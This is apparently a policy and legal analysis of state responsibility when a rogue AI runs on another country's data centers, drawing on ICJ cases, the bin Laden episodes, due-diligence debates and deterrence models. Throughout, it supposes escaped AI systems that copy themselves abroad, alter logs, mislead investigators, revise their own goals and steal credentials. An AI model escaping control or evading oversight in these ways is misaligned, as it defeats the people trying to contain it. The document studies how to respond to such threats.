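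Investigators could adapt the experts' night test to a rogue AI. They might rent the same number of chips in the same data center through a similar shell company, and measure how long the government took to detect the rental. If the government detected it within a week, it could hardly claim to have missed the AI for six months. The test would need the government's cooperation, though, and its monitoring might have improved since the AI was there.

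The evidence that Pakistan knew about bin Laden falls well short of the standard set in the Corfu Channel case. Albania's lookouts were watching the water where the mines lay, but the officials who failed to notice bin Laden's house missed many other houses too. A court would need evidence that Pakistan's generals had been paying attention to that house.

A victim state also has to be careful not to break international law when it collects evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ used what British minesweepers had found, but ruled unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. A state that broke into a foreign data center to copy its logs might likewise prove its case but violate the host state's sovereignty.

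### Inability: smuggled arms and remote rebels

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States defended its actions partly by claiming that Nicaragua was sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador. The judges accepted that weapons had passed through Nicaragua until early 1981, but not that its government was responsible. El Salvador, Honduras and the United States had also failed to stop the traffic, and the judges thought it unreasonable to expect more diligence from Nicaragua than those three countries had managed together. They also thought that limited smuggling could realistically go on without the Nicaraguan government's knowledge.

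The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented and thought Nicaragua's leaders had supplied the rebels. The United States had also withdrawn from the case, so the majority did not hear its best evidence. Still, the comparison with other countries is useful. No government could be sure of finding a rogue AI on one or two rented servers, so a victim could hardly fault the host state for missing one.

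*Congo v. Uganda* (2005) is closer to inability to stop. The Congo sued Uganda for invading it, and Uganda replied that for years the Congo, then called Zaire, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from the mountains along the border. The rebels were widely known to be there, but the area was far from the capital and had almost no government presence, and neither country had been able to stop them. The judges held that Zaire's inaction did not amount to tolerating the rebels.

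Three of the seventeen judges would not have rejected this claim. Judge Peter Tomka argued that difficult terrain and absent officials do not relieve a state of its duty of vigilance. Judge Pieter Kooijmans thought the Congo should have had to show it had made credible efforts. Their approach would suit cases involving a rogue AI better, because only the host state knows what it tried to do. Even under the majority's approach, a government that had lost control of a province could rely on the ruling much more easily than one whose inspectors could drive to the data center in an hour.

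### Partnership: when others' acts become the state's own

Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, whatever a state organ does in that role is an act of the state, whether the organ is a ministry, an army or an intelligence agency. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders while acting in an official capacity. If an ISI officer ran a secret desk to protect bin Laden, as Carlotta Gall's source claimed, that protection was probably Pakistan's act even if the army chief knew nothing about it. His ignorance would not be a legal defense, though it would matter to a government deciding how to respond.

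Article 8 covers people outside the government who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The *Nicaragua* judges had already set a very demanding test for control. The United States had armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted it held responsible for their abuses of civilians. The judges held that a state must have had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that a state did not meet this test by financing, organizing and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning its operation as a whole.

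The United States still lost most of the case because it was responsible for its own acts. Arming and training the contras violated the ban on using force, and funding them was unlawful intervention. A state that gives a rogue AI protected computers so that the AI can attack a neighbor could likewise be responsible for that help without being responsible for every attack.

A state can also take over acts that began without it. On November 4, 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In its 1980 judgment, the ICJ found no proof that the militants were acting for Iran at that point. Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had urged students to step up their attacks on the United States, but only in general terms. The court still held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, because Iranian officials had received urgent calls for help and had the means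 to respond. They had ended an earlier attack on the embassy in February.

Two weeks later Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over Iran's deposed shah. The judges held that this approval, and the decision to prolong the occupation, had turned the militants into agents of the state. Under the general rule in Article 11, conduct becomes a state's own to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The International Law Commission explains that general support or approval is not enough. A president who only praised a rogue AI for humiliating an enemy would probably not have adopted its attacks, but one who kept the AI's power on and announced that the attacks would continue until the enemy lifted its sanctions probably would have.

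### Between complicity and failure to prevent

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from the town of Srebrenica. Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, had given those forces money, weapons and officers. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ ruled that the killings were genocide but not an act of the Serbian state, because the forces were not its organs and Serbia had not directed or effectively controlled the operation.

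The judges then considered two lesser charges. Complicity in genocide requires a positive act of assistance by a state whose organs know that genocide is under way or about to begin. This charge failed because Bosnia had not proved that anyone told the authorities in Belgrade of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. Failure to prevent genocide requires only an omission. A state is responsible if it knew, or ought to have known, that there was a serious danger of genocide, even if it was not certain that genocide would occur.

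Serbia lost on that charge. On July 14, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had expressed serious concern about Srebrenica to Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president. Milošević knew how deeply the Bosnian Serbs hated the town's population, and his government had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did. Serbia claimed that it had been powerless, but it did not show that it had tried anything. The judges added that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded.

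This would answer a host government that leaves a rogue AI running because other copies exist abroad. If every host reasoned this way, no host would remove its copy. But the judges limited their ruling to the Genocide Convention and said they were not establishing a general duty to prevent. They also held that a state breaches the duty only if the genocide happens. By analogy, a government that ignored a dangerous AI might not breach a similar duty until the AI did serious harm.

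Bosnia won on the lesser charge but received no compensation, because nobody could show with sufficient certainty that Serbian efforts would have averted the killings. The judges had also declined to demand full copies of the minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, important evidence that Bosnia wanted and that Serbia had partly blacked out. *Corfu Channel* allows a victim to draw inferences when the accused controls the evidence, but it does not oblige a court to draw them.

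Under the 2007 judgment, assistance can amount to complicity if a state continues it after learning what the recipient is doing. If a state-owned company sells electricity to a data center and the government then learns that a rogue AI is running there, a victim could argue that every further day of supply is assistance. The government would reply that it had merely left an ordinary contract in place. Under the earlier decision procedure, this would count as tolerance, but no court has had to decide which side is right.

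### Willful blindness and Article 16

None of the five judgments sets out a test for willful blindness, and international law has no agreed counterpart to the American test. The closest debate concerns Article 16, which makes a state responsible for helping another state break international law. The helping state must act "with knowledge of the circumstances", and the act it assists must be one that would also be unlawful if the helping state committed it. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of the commentary, the helping state must also intend the act to happen, and the act must happen, but the help need not have been essential.

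Miles Jackson's book *Complicity in International Law* (2015) and Harriet Moynihan's Chatham House paper *Aiding and Assisting* (2016) are among the fuller treatments of what a helper must know. Moynihan argues that willful blindness can satisfy Article 16 if a state has credible evidence of illegality and deliberately avoids learning more. Otherwise a government could sell weapons to an army it strongly suspected of massacres, and protect itself by telling its embassy to stop reporting on them. She does not extend the argument to a state that merely should have known.

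The argument against treating willful blindness as knowledge is that Article 16 refers only to knowledge. According to the commentary, a state unaware of how another intends to use its aid bears no responsibility, and the judges in *Bosnia v. Serbia* required an accomplice to have "full knowledge of the facts". A looser standard might also discourage states from giving useful help to imperfect governments. Moynihan's version partly meets this concern, because it would hold responsible only a state that had credible evidence and took steps to avoid more. But it extends the ordinary meaning of "knowledge", and no ICJ judgment has endorsed it.

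The dispute would affect hosts of a rogue AI only indirectly, because Article 16 covers help given to another state, and an AI is not a state. The article would apply if one country used the AI to attack another, and a third country that owned the data center avoided asking what its customer was doing. Courts might also apply the same rule to help given to a non-state. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges consulted Article 16 to interpret complicity, although the Bosnian Serb forces were not a state.

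### Which rules could apply to a rogue AI

If a state's own forces deploy an AI, the AI's actions count as the state's. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* bases this conclusion on Article 4, because the military command that authorized the system is a state organ, whoever or whatever carried out the attack. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that a state also assumes responsibility for the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deploying AI, citing Article 7 on officials who exceed their authority.

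This reasoning might still hold after a military AI escaped, since the state had chosen to build and deploy it. But a system that no official can command is no longer exercising the state's authority in any ordinary sense. Either way, the argument concerns the state that built the AI. If the AI moved to a data center in another country, its new host would not have authorized anything.

Article 8 is a poor fit for a rogue AI. It refers to "a person or group of persons", and an AI is neither under current law. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that there may be no person behind the AI either, because an agent's owner may die while it keeps running, or may hide behind shell companies. Giving AIs legal personhood would solve only part of the problem, because Article 8 also requires the state to instruct, direct or control whoever acts, and an AI that a government effectively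 controls is not rogue. The article could apply if a government instructed the AI to carry out a particular attack and the AI did so while remaining free to refuse, but only if a court treated the AI as a person.

Article 11 is more promising because it refers to "conduct" without mentioning persons. But it would probably apply only to a reckless government, since a host that benefits from an AI's attacks has good reason to deny any connection to them. In most cases a victim would have to rely on what the host's officials did or failed to do. Article 4 attributes their conduct to the state, so the AI's legal status does not matter.

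| Host's position | What a victim would have to prove | What the host would be responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | That officials knowingly helped the AI, or adopted its attacks as the state's own | The help itself, or the attacks if it adopted them |
| Tolerance | That officials knew and could have taken reasonable steps | Failing to act |
| Willful blindness | That officials avoided confirming a well-founded suspicion, or should have known anyway | Failing to act, if the court accepts less than actual knowledge |
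| Inability | For a claim to succeed, that the host did less than it reasonably could | Nothing, if it did what it could |

Domestic law has a similar gap. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that OpenAI would be liable for the Hugging Face break-in if a human employee had done it, but that American law treats an AI agent's break-in very differently. Lawyers may have to show that the company was negligent, much as a victim state may have to show that the host state was.

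### Due diligence in cyberspace

Due diligence is a duty to make reasonable efforts, so a state that tries properly and fails has not breached it. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), draws two conditions from *Corfu Channel*. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

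Governments disagree about whether the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page by a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, lists Australia, France, Germany, Japan and others as accepting a binding duty, and Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among those that have described it as a voluntary norm. Israel argues that due diligence developed mainly in environmental law, where a government can oversee a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized. This argument is weaker for a rogue AI, because the data center it needs is similar to a power plant: a large building that needs permits and a grid connection, and that the government can inspect.

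*Cyber due diligence in international law* (Dias and Coco, 2022) argues that states already owe a patchwork of protective duties online, whether or not there is a single rule for cyberspace. The International Law Commission may eventually reduce the uncertainty. It took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, but the first report by its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, in 2026 mostly surveys existing law.

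#### Whether a state must actually know

The most important disagreement for a rogue AI is over whether constructive knowledge is enough. In the positions that CCDCOE collects, New Zealand holds that any binding duty should require actual knowledge, while the Netherlands, Norway and the African Union would also hold a state responsible if it should have known. Ireland agrees with them in principle, but says that states have no shared understanding of when constructive knowledge is enough.

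Both sides can cite *Corfu Channel* on whether a state must actually have known or whether it is enough that it ought to have known. The duty it describes applies to a state that "knowingly" allows the use of its territory. But the judges also said that control of territory does not *by itself* show that a state ought to have known, which suggests that actual knowledge is not the only kind that counts. In a separate opinion, Judge Alejandro Álvarez went much further and argued that a state has a duty to know about harmful acts wherever it has local authorities. That would make every host state with a working police force responsible, and the majority did not adopt it.

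Norway uses a more practical test, which is whether the state would have become aware "in the normal course of events". A state is more likely to fail this test if it misses well-known, easily detected malware than if it misses something new and sophisticated. The energy ministry that saw only monthly totals would have a reasonable defense under this test until the engineer's letter arrived. After that, doing nothing would count against the ministry, whatever the deputy minister privately believed.

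Human rights law also limits constructive knowledge. ORF's *The responsibility to inspect* traces the idea to the European Court of Human Rights' 1998 *Osman* judgment, about a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The judges asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, and found that they did not. On this approach, a warning that a particular model had moved to a particular country might establish constructive knowledge, but a general warning that AIs might escape would not.

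If the duty requires actual knowledge, a government can avoid it through willful blindness. A minister could cancel every audit and truthfully say that the government never knew. Under a "should have known" standard, canceling the audits would not help, because the cancellation is evidence of what the government would otherwise have learned. Courts could also treat willful blindness as actual knowledge, as Moynihan proposes for Article 16, but states have not agreed on this.

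Notice can partly make up for a lack of proof that the state knew. According to UNIDIR, a UN group of government experts agreed in 2021 that the voluntary norm covers a state that is aware of wrongful activity or "has been notified in good faith". Austria gives the example of a state that knows it is hosting a criminal hacking group, but rejects a victim's report and refuses to investigate. Austria considers that a breach. Refusing to investigate would be harder to condemn if the host did not know about the hackers and the notice contained little evidence.

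Even the states that accept constructive knowledge do not expect constant surveillance. Austria expects a state to have a minimum of government capacity but says it need not monitor its networks at all times, while the African Union adjusts the duty to each state's money and expertise. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, told his fellow Commission members that "ought to have known" needs much fuller analysis, and noted that better technology raises the standard of what a state should know. Under such a rule, the United States would be held to a higher standard than a country with one data center and no inspectors. The rule could also penalize a government for buying better monitoring equipment, unless courts also penalized governments that could afford the equipment but did not buy it.

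### Extending the duty to AI agents

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, written in 2025 by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, says the existing duty arguably covers AI agents. States would have to try to prevent or reduce the harm that agents on their territory do abroad, whether the cause was misuse or malfunction. This would include harm by a rogue AI, since the duty would not depend on finding a person who meant to cause it.

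Due diligence seems to apply even when no human intended the harm, although Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* claims that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all "depend on identifiable human intent". One of the founding cases on due diligence, the *Trail Smelter* arbitration of 1941, concerned fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter onto American farms. Nobody intended the damage, but Canada was responsible because harm was crossing the border from its territory.

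A more serious difficulty is that the UN norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which only states and a few other legal persons can commit. Taken literally, it would not cover a criminal gang or a rogue AI acting for nobody. Governments generally ignore this problem when they discuss hackers. The Netherlands says it does not matter whether a state is behind an attack, and claims the right to ask another country to shut down the servers involved even if nobody has established who is responsible. Costa Rica avoids the problem by also recognizing a duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, whoever or whatever causes it and whether or not the activity is lawful. A victim of a rogue AI would be wise to rely on that duty, although fewer states have accepted it outside environmental law.

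Foreseeability is another obstacle. Just Security concedes that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harms, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. This excuse is weaker since the break-ins of summer 2026, because a government with a large data center industry could no longer plausibly call an escape unimaginable. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect the AI in its own country, and *Osman* suggests that a court might accept this.

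Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue for a broader duty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that states should not postpone action against serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. If they are right, a government could break the law by having no way to look for a rogue AI, even before one arrived. But they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Human rights duties also mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, while a rogue AI's victims may all be abroad. And a duty to regulate AI companies would not specify how often a government should inspect its data centers.

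At a November 2025 workshop on AI in military cyber operations, some participants thought existing rules were generally sufficient because AI changed the scale of such operations but not their nature. Others expected AI to develop too quickly for anyone to be confident of that, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). However, the workshop was about AI that states use, and those systems have a commander whose decisions a court can examine.

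Proof may be a bigger problem than the content of the rules. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) warns that AI agents make it harder to trace who acted and can generate false signals that mislead investigators. Under a due diligence claim, a victim state would not have to prove who controlled the AI, but it would still have to prove that the AI was running in the host's territory and that the host knew or should have known. An AI might leave the data center and alter its logs before any court could send an expert to inspect the site, whereas Albania's lookouts in the Corfu Channel case could not have moved the mines after the explosions.

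## Choosing a response when the state's position is uncertain

A government threatened by a rogue AI will usually have to act before it knows whether the host state is the AI's partner, tolerates it, avoids finding out about it or cannot detect it. Waiting for a court to decide could give the AI months or years to spread. But a response that suits one of these positions may do harm if the host is in another. The best choice therefore depends on how likely each position is and how much harm each mistake would do.

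### Matching responses to positions

A state that cannot detect or stop the AI should get technical help, such as experts to join the search or generators to keep its hospitals running while it cuts the power. Threats would achieve little, because the government already wants the AI gone.

Help alone won't get a willfully blind government to investigate, because it has chosen not to look. Other states should demand an inspection by a fixed date, with their own experts present. If the government agrees, it can no longer avoid learning what the inspectors find. Refusing without a good reason would give other states evidence against it.

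A government that tolerates the AI already knows about it, so other states need to set a deadline for acting against it and penalties for missing that deadline. Byman recommends starting with publicity, which embarrassed the Saudi royal family into at least appearing cooperative after September 2001. Symbolic penalties such as travel bans on leaders would come next, followed by serious economic ones. Both sides should understand what each sanction punishes and what would end it.

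A country is either on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism or off it, so a government gains little from partial cooperation. Sudan was still listed in 2008, although the Bush administration called it a strong partner against terrorism. Sanctions over a rogue AI should instead ease in steps, as the host preserves the data center's logs, admits inspectors and finally cuts the power. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before eliminating the threat puts everyone back where they started, so some sanctions should remain until inspectors have searched for dormant copies.

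A partner state benefits from the AI, so other states have to make the partnership do it more harm than good. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) gives a condition for deterring an adversary that gains B if it attacks and nobody responds, and loses C if somebody does. The adversary attacks if it thinks the chance of a response is below B/(B + C). If stolen passwords were worth 30 to a host government and the penalty for accepting them were 70, it would accept them unless it expected a response at least 30% of the time. Doubling the penalty would lower that threshold to about 18%.

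The penalty for a state that partners with a rogue AI could include force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states can deter rivals' dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They reason that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. To keep such threats from causing a war, they want states to say clearly how they would escalate and to build data centers far from cities.

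These threats might deter the host government without deterring the AI, which may have copies elsewhere. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls such an adversary a blind spot, because defense planners prepare for states and human groups. Planners would have one unusual advantage because the developer would normally still have the original model. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that defenders with a similar system could test how an attacking AI would respond to provocation, but that the tests would be of little value if someone had since updated the attacker. The tests would also be of little value if an escaped model had revised its own goals.

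Other states also have to weigh the host's guilt separately from the danger. Gruetzemacher's containment measures become harsher as an incident becomes more severe, whoever is to blame. If an AI were about to release a pathogen, other states might be justified in cutting the power to an innocent host's data center. Bombing a data center would not be justified if the AI there were only mining cryptocurrency, even if the host state were the AI's partner.

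### What each mistake costs

Punishing a state that was merely unable to detect the AI would alienate the government best placed to help. Its technicians know the building where the AI is running, and its police can enter lawfully. Other governments would also learn that admitting to a rogue AI brings sanctions. The opposite mistake is to send help to a state that is working with the AI. Its officials could learn from the visiting engineers what investigators know and pass it on to the AI. Even warning such a state could give the AI time to leave.

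The table below gives illustrative damage scores for four responses, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each score combines the damage the AI does afterwards with the damage caused by the response itself.

| Response | Partnership | Tolerance | Willful blindness | Inability to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help only | 90 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Demand an inspection and offer help | 80 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
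| Impose sanctions at once | 60 | 30 | 40 | 75 |
| Strike the data center | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 |

To compare the responses, a government multiplies the loss under each position by the probability of that position, then adds the results across the row. The earlier worked example ended with probabilities of 1% for partnership, 5% for tolerance, 28% for willful blindness and 66% for inability. On those figures, demanding an inspection has an expected loss of 18, compared with 28 for offering help only, 63 for sanctions and 79 for a strike.

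Investigators who started with a much more hostile view of the host reached different probabilities and judged willful blindness most likely. A demand for inspection would still be their best response, with an expected loss of 26, compared with 47 for the next best, offering help only. Allies who disagree about a host's guilt may therefore be able to agree on what to do. If partnership and inability were the only possibilities, the same loss estimates would favor a strike over a demand only when the probability of partnership was above 65%.

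These figures apply only if the AI stays where it is while the host considers the demand. If it could copy itself abroad within hours, making a demand would be much riskier, and other states might have to choose between acting secretly and not acting at all.

### Afghanistan in 2001

On September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush said the United States would make no distinction between the terrorists who had attacked it and those who harbored them. A week later Congress authorized force against both. On September 20 Bush told the Taliban to surrender al-Qaeda's leaders and close its camps, or "share in their fate". The Taliban asked for evidence of bin Laden's guilt and would not hand him over. American and British forces began bombing on October 7. A week later a senior Taliban official offered to discuss sending bin Laden to a third country if the bombing stopped, but Bush refused.

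The Taliban clearly knew they were hosting bin Laden, who had lived openly under their protection for years. In October 1999 the UN Security Council demanded that they surrender him, and it imposed sanctions when they refused. By 2001 other states had tried notice, a deadline and economic pressure. Byman, who criticizes much of the Bush administration's policy on state sponsors, considers the invasion of Afghanistan a legitimate act of counterterrorism.

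Treating harboring as equal to attacking makes tolerance much less attractive, because a passive host can no longer count on a milder response than an active one. But it also gives a government that already tolerates a group less reason to avoid helping it. For example, a state that expected the same bombing whether it tolerated a rogue AI or worked with it might decide to accept passwords the AI had stolen.

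The war drove the Taliban from power in about two months, but bin Laden escaped to Pakistan, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. Removing a host government does not necessarily remove the group it hosted, and this would be an even greater problem with software. *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (Levi 2008) argues that if terrorists attacked the United States with a North Korean nuclear weapon, retaliation should be strong enough to be credible but stop short of overthrowing the regime. Its leaders would then still have a reason to help find any other weapons they had transferred. A government that had partnered with an AI might likewise know where the other copies were, but it would have no reason to tell anyone if it expected to be overthrown anyway.

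### Abbottabad in 2011

In 2011 the United States had a much less certain case against Pakistan. Months before the raid, it considered coordinating with other countries, including Pakistan, but rejected the idea for fear of a leak, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA Director Panetta Feared Pakistan Would 'Jeopardize the Mission'*. President Obama's other options included bombing the house with B-2s or firing cruise missiles at it. American officials ruled out air strikes because they could have killed too many bystanders, according to Dawn.

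#### The leak threshold

Silence could be reasonable even without proof that Pakistan was complicit. Let p be the chance that telling the host leads to a leak to the target, L the loss from such a leak, and C the extra loss from acting alone. Telling the host makes sense only if p × L < C. If L is 100 and C is 20, the chance of a leak must be below 20%.

The risk that a host government will leak a plan to act against a rogue AI is different from the probability that the government is guilty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the host's leaders are protecting the AI, and that if they are, there is a 90% chance they would warn it. If they are honest, there is still a 15% chance that a careless clerk or a compromised email account gives the plan away. The total risk of a leak is 22.5%, which justifies silence even though the leaders are probably innocent. Other states should therefore not treat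 a decision to act without telling the host as an accusation or as evidence of its guilt.

The basic inequality assumes that the target is at the suspected location. American analysts were far from sure that bin Laden was in the house. If he was not, a leak would have done little harm, but the United States would still have suffered most of the harm from acting alone. At 70% confidence that he was there, the expected loss from a leak falls from 100 to 70, and the threshold rises to about 29%. Weak evidence about a target's location is therefore a reason to tell the host more.

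With a rogue AI, both L and C could be much larger. If a leak let the AI copy itself to ten more countries, L might be 500. If acting alone meant bombing a data center, C might be 200, and the threshold would be 40%. If a cyber operation could disable the same machines with a C of 20, the threshold would be only 4%. A government can also lower p by telling a single minister in person an hour before the operation, although the host would then have less time to help.

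Governments may underestimate C because other people bear much of it. While the CIA was watching the house in Abbottabad, it had a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, run a vaccination campaign to try to get DNA from bin Laden's family. Pakistan later imprisoned him, and the scheme deepened suspicion of health workers in a country still fighting polio.

#### After the raid

Relations between the two countries worsened. Pakistan sent home American military trainers, and in July 2011 the United States withheld about $800 million in military aid, roughly a third of the annual total. In November American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at the Afghan border, and Pakistan closed its roads to NATO supplies until July 2012. But the United States did not break off relations or list Pakistan as a sponsor of terrorism, and it later released much of the money.

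This was a sensible response to a state that might have been bin Laden's partner, willfully blind to him, or merely unable to detect him. The United States could restore the aid if Pakistan proved innocent, but it could not have undone a war. It also needed Pakistan's roads and its help in keeping nuclear weapons secure. However, the moderate response gave Pakistan's generals little reason to explain what had happened. A state that finds a rogue AI abroad should make the return of any withheld aid depend on an inquiry with access to the records.

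### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force on another state's territory. The main exceptions are that state's consent, Security Council authorization, and self-defense against an armed attack. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, self-defense can include force against a nonstate group in a country that has not consented, if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with the group. The group must have carried out an armed attack or, on many accounts, be about to carry one out.

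Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), traces the argument through earlier conflicts. South Africa used a version of it to justify an operation in Zambia in 1980, as did Israel in Lebanon in 1981 and Turkey in northern Iraq in 1996. The US State Department's legal adviser said the Abbottabad raid fell under the same principles. The United States also relied on the doctrine when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria in 2014.

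Critics object that the victim judges its own case and that, in practice, only powerful states can use the doctrine. Mexico has challenged it repeatedly and convened an informal Security Council meeting on the subject in 2021. Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, examines the doctrine alongside two alternatives. The first applies when the group's attack counts as the state's own. The second, based on a UN definition of aggression, applies when a state is substantially involved in sending armed bands. In the case of a rogue AI, either alternative would largely limit force to hosts that are partners, while the doctrine could allow force against a host in any of the four positions.

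The doctrine's tests for inability include whether a state has met its due diligence obligations, responded to earlier attacks, investigated them and arrested those responsible. Some versions also count a lack of resources as inability. Terranova argues that this would be dangerous when nonstate groups use AI as a weapon, because the poorest states are the least able to defend against it and would lose the protection of their sovereignty for being poor. Of the four remedies she considers, she prefers dropping "unable" from the doctrine. The others are encouraging states to show greater ability, regulating AI more strictly and investing in defenses against it.

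Terranova's article concerns people who use AI weapons, and a rogue AI fits the doctrine less well. It may not count as a nonstate actor, and most of what it does may not be an armed attack. Shutting down a hospital's power and killing patients might qualify, but stealing files is espionage. The doctrine would therefore not permit a victim state to bomb a data center merely because an AI running there had read that state's government email.

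Dropping "unable" could still leave a victim a lawful way to stop a deadly AI in a country too weak to act, because a weak government can consent to foreign help. If it knows about the AI, cannot stop it and turns away engineers who could, it has become unwilling. The case is harder when a government honestly disbelieves the evidence and so refuses help. Other states should then have to show it their evidence and offer a joint inspection before they use force, unless the AI would kill people in the meantime. In the leading article on the doctrine (2012), Ashley Deeks similarly prioritizes seeking the territorial state's consent or cooperation over acting alone.

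### Liability that does not depend on knowledge

Most of these responses come after a host has made its choice, but liability rules can influence whether it looks for the AI. Under fault-based liability, a state pays only if it knew about the AI or was careless, while strict liability makes it pay for harm done from its territory even without fault.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that it is hosting a rogue AI. It would lose 1 unit by searching and another 20 by removing the AI, so searching has an expected loss of 3. If other states impose a penalty of 50 only on governments that knew, a government that doesn't search loses nothing. Under strict liability, where the penalty applies whether or not the government knew, not searching has an expected loss of 5, so the government has a reason to search. This holds only if other states are likely enough to trace the harm to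 the right country. If they managed it half the time, the expected loss from not searching would be 2.5, which is again less than the loss from searching.

Under a "should have known" standard, the victim would have to prove what a reasonable search would have found. Strict liability does not require that proof, but it makes a poor country with conscientious inspectors pay the same as a rich one that cancelled its audits.

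#### The debate over nuclear terrorism

American strategists argued about these rules in the years after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. They feared that terrorists might get a bomb from a state that had sold it, lost it or guarded it badly. In February 2008 Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, said the United States would hold "fully accountable" any state that supported or enabled terrorists' efforts to get weapons of mass destruction. Levi notes that this appeared to cover even accidental loss. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) proposed a "negligence doctrine", close to strict liability despite its name, under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material the terrorists had used.

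Under civil nuclear law, the operator of a power plant is liable for damage even if it did nothing wrong. Decker (2011), in *Before the First Bomb Goes Off*, used this as a model for how states could be liable for their nuclear material. Penalties would depend on the certainty of the evidence, the harm done and the state's intent. In the foreword, Graham Allison suggested that states which had met a "gold standard" of security and opened their safeguards to outsiders would be less culpable if a theft still happened. A similar standard for data centers would reward governments for inspecting them before anything went wrong.

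Levi opposed threatening Russia or Pakistan over lax security. Their leaders had more reason to fear a nuclear attack on Moscow or Islamabad than American retaliation, and a threat to bomb Russia was not credible. He wanted the United States to rule out retaliation against states that reported a theft, and to get its allies to do the same. It could still press countries on their everyday security, for example by attaching conditions to arms sales.

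Levi made an exception for North Korea, whose leaders might sell a weapon deliberately. The United States would almost never be able to prove that they had authorized a sale, so punishing only authorized sales would leave a large loophole. He therefore wanted the United States to treat authorized and unauthorized transfers alike. A government that can plausibly deny knowing about a rogue AI could use the same loophole.

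#### Whether strict liability makes states hide what they find

The most serious objection to strict liability is that it discourages honesty. If a government finds that a rogue AI on its territory has already attacked another country, reporting the attack means admitting that it owes the penalty, so it might quietly delete the AI and the logs. Other states would then lose the evidence they needed to find other copies. Levi feared that states might likewise hide thefts of nuclear material, when a few days' warning might prevent an explosion.

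The strength of this objection depends on how likely the government is to keep the secret. Suppose the government says nothing and others have a 30% chance of tracing the AI to its territory. The expected penalty for silence is then 30% of the full penalty, so the government will report the AI only if doing so reduces the penalty by more than 70%. If the chance of tracing is 90%, a reduction of just over 10% is enough. Levi uses the same reasoning to distinguish North Korea, whose material he thought the United States could probably identify, from Russia and Pakistan, whose leaders had a reasonable chance of hiding a theft.

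Strict liability should therefore come with a nearly complete exemption for governments that report promptly and preserve the evidence. Levi considered a related idea, punishing only states that failed to report a theft, and rejected it partly because nobody could tell whether officials had known in advance. Strict liability with this exemption avoids that problem because a government's liability would depend on whether it reported the AI, not on what it had known.

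His other objection still applies. Any threat of punishment discourages states from sharing information for their own security, because that information can later help others trace an attack to them. Governments might refuse foreign-made power meters for that reason. Offering money could help. Decker describes how American jurisdictions adopted laws requiring people to report suspected child abuse after such laws became a condition of federal funding. Rich countries could likewise pay for data center monitoring in countries that required operators to report signs of a rogue AI.

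Strict liability is also easier to defend as a basis for compensation than for force. Making a blameless government help pay for damage may be harsh, but bombing it would be much worse. The nuclear comparison has another limit, because a state that loses a bomb chose to build it. If a model escaped from an American company and settled in a poor country's only data center, the host would have done much less to create the danger. The developer's country should then bear most of the liability, and the host should pay more only if it had avoided looking for the model.

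### Deterrence when the evidence may point to the wrong state

In 1998 hackers broke into US military networks while Washington was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators suspected Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the case to introduce a mathematical model of deterrence when a victim may blame the wrong state.

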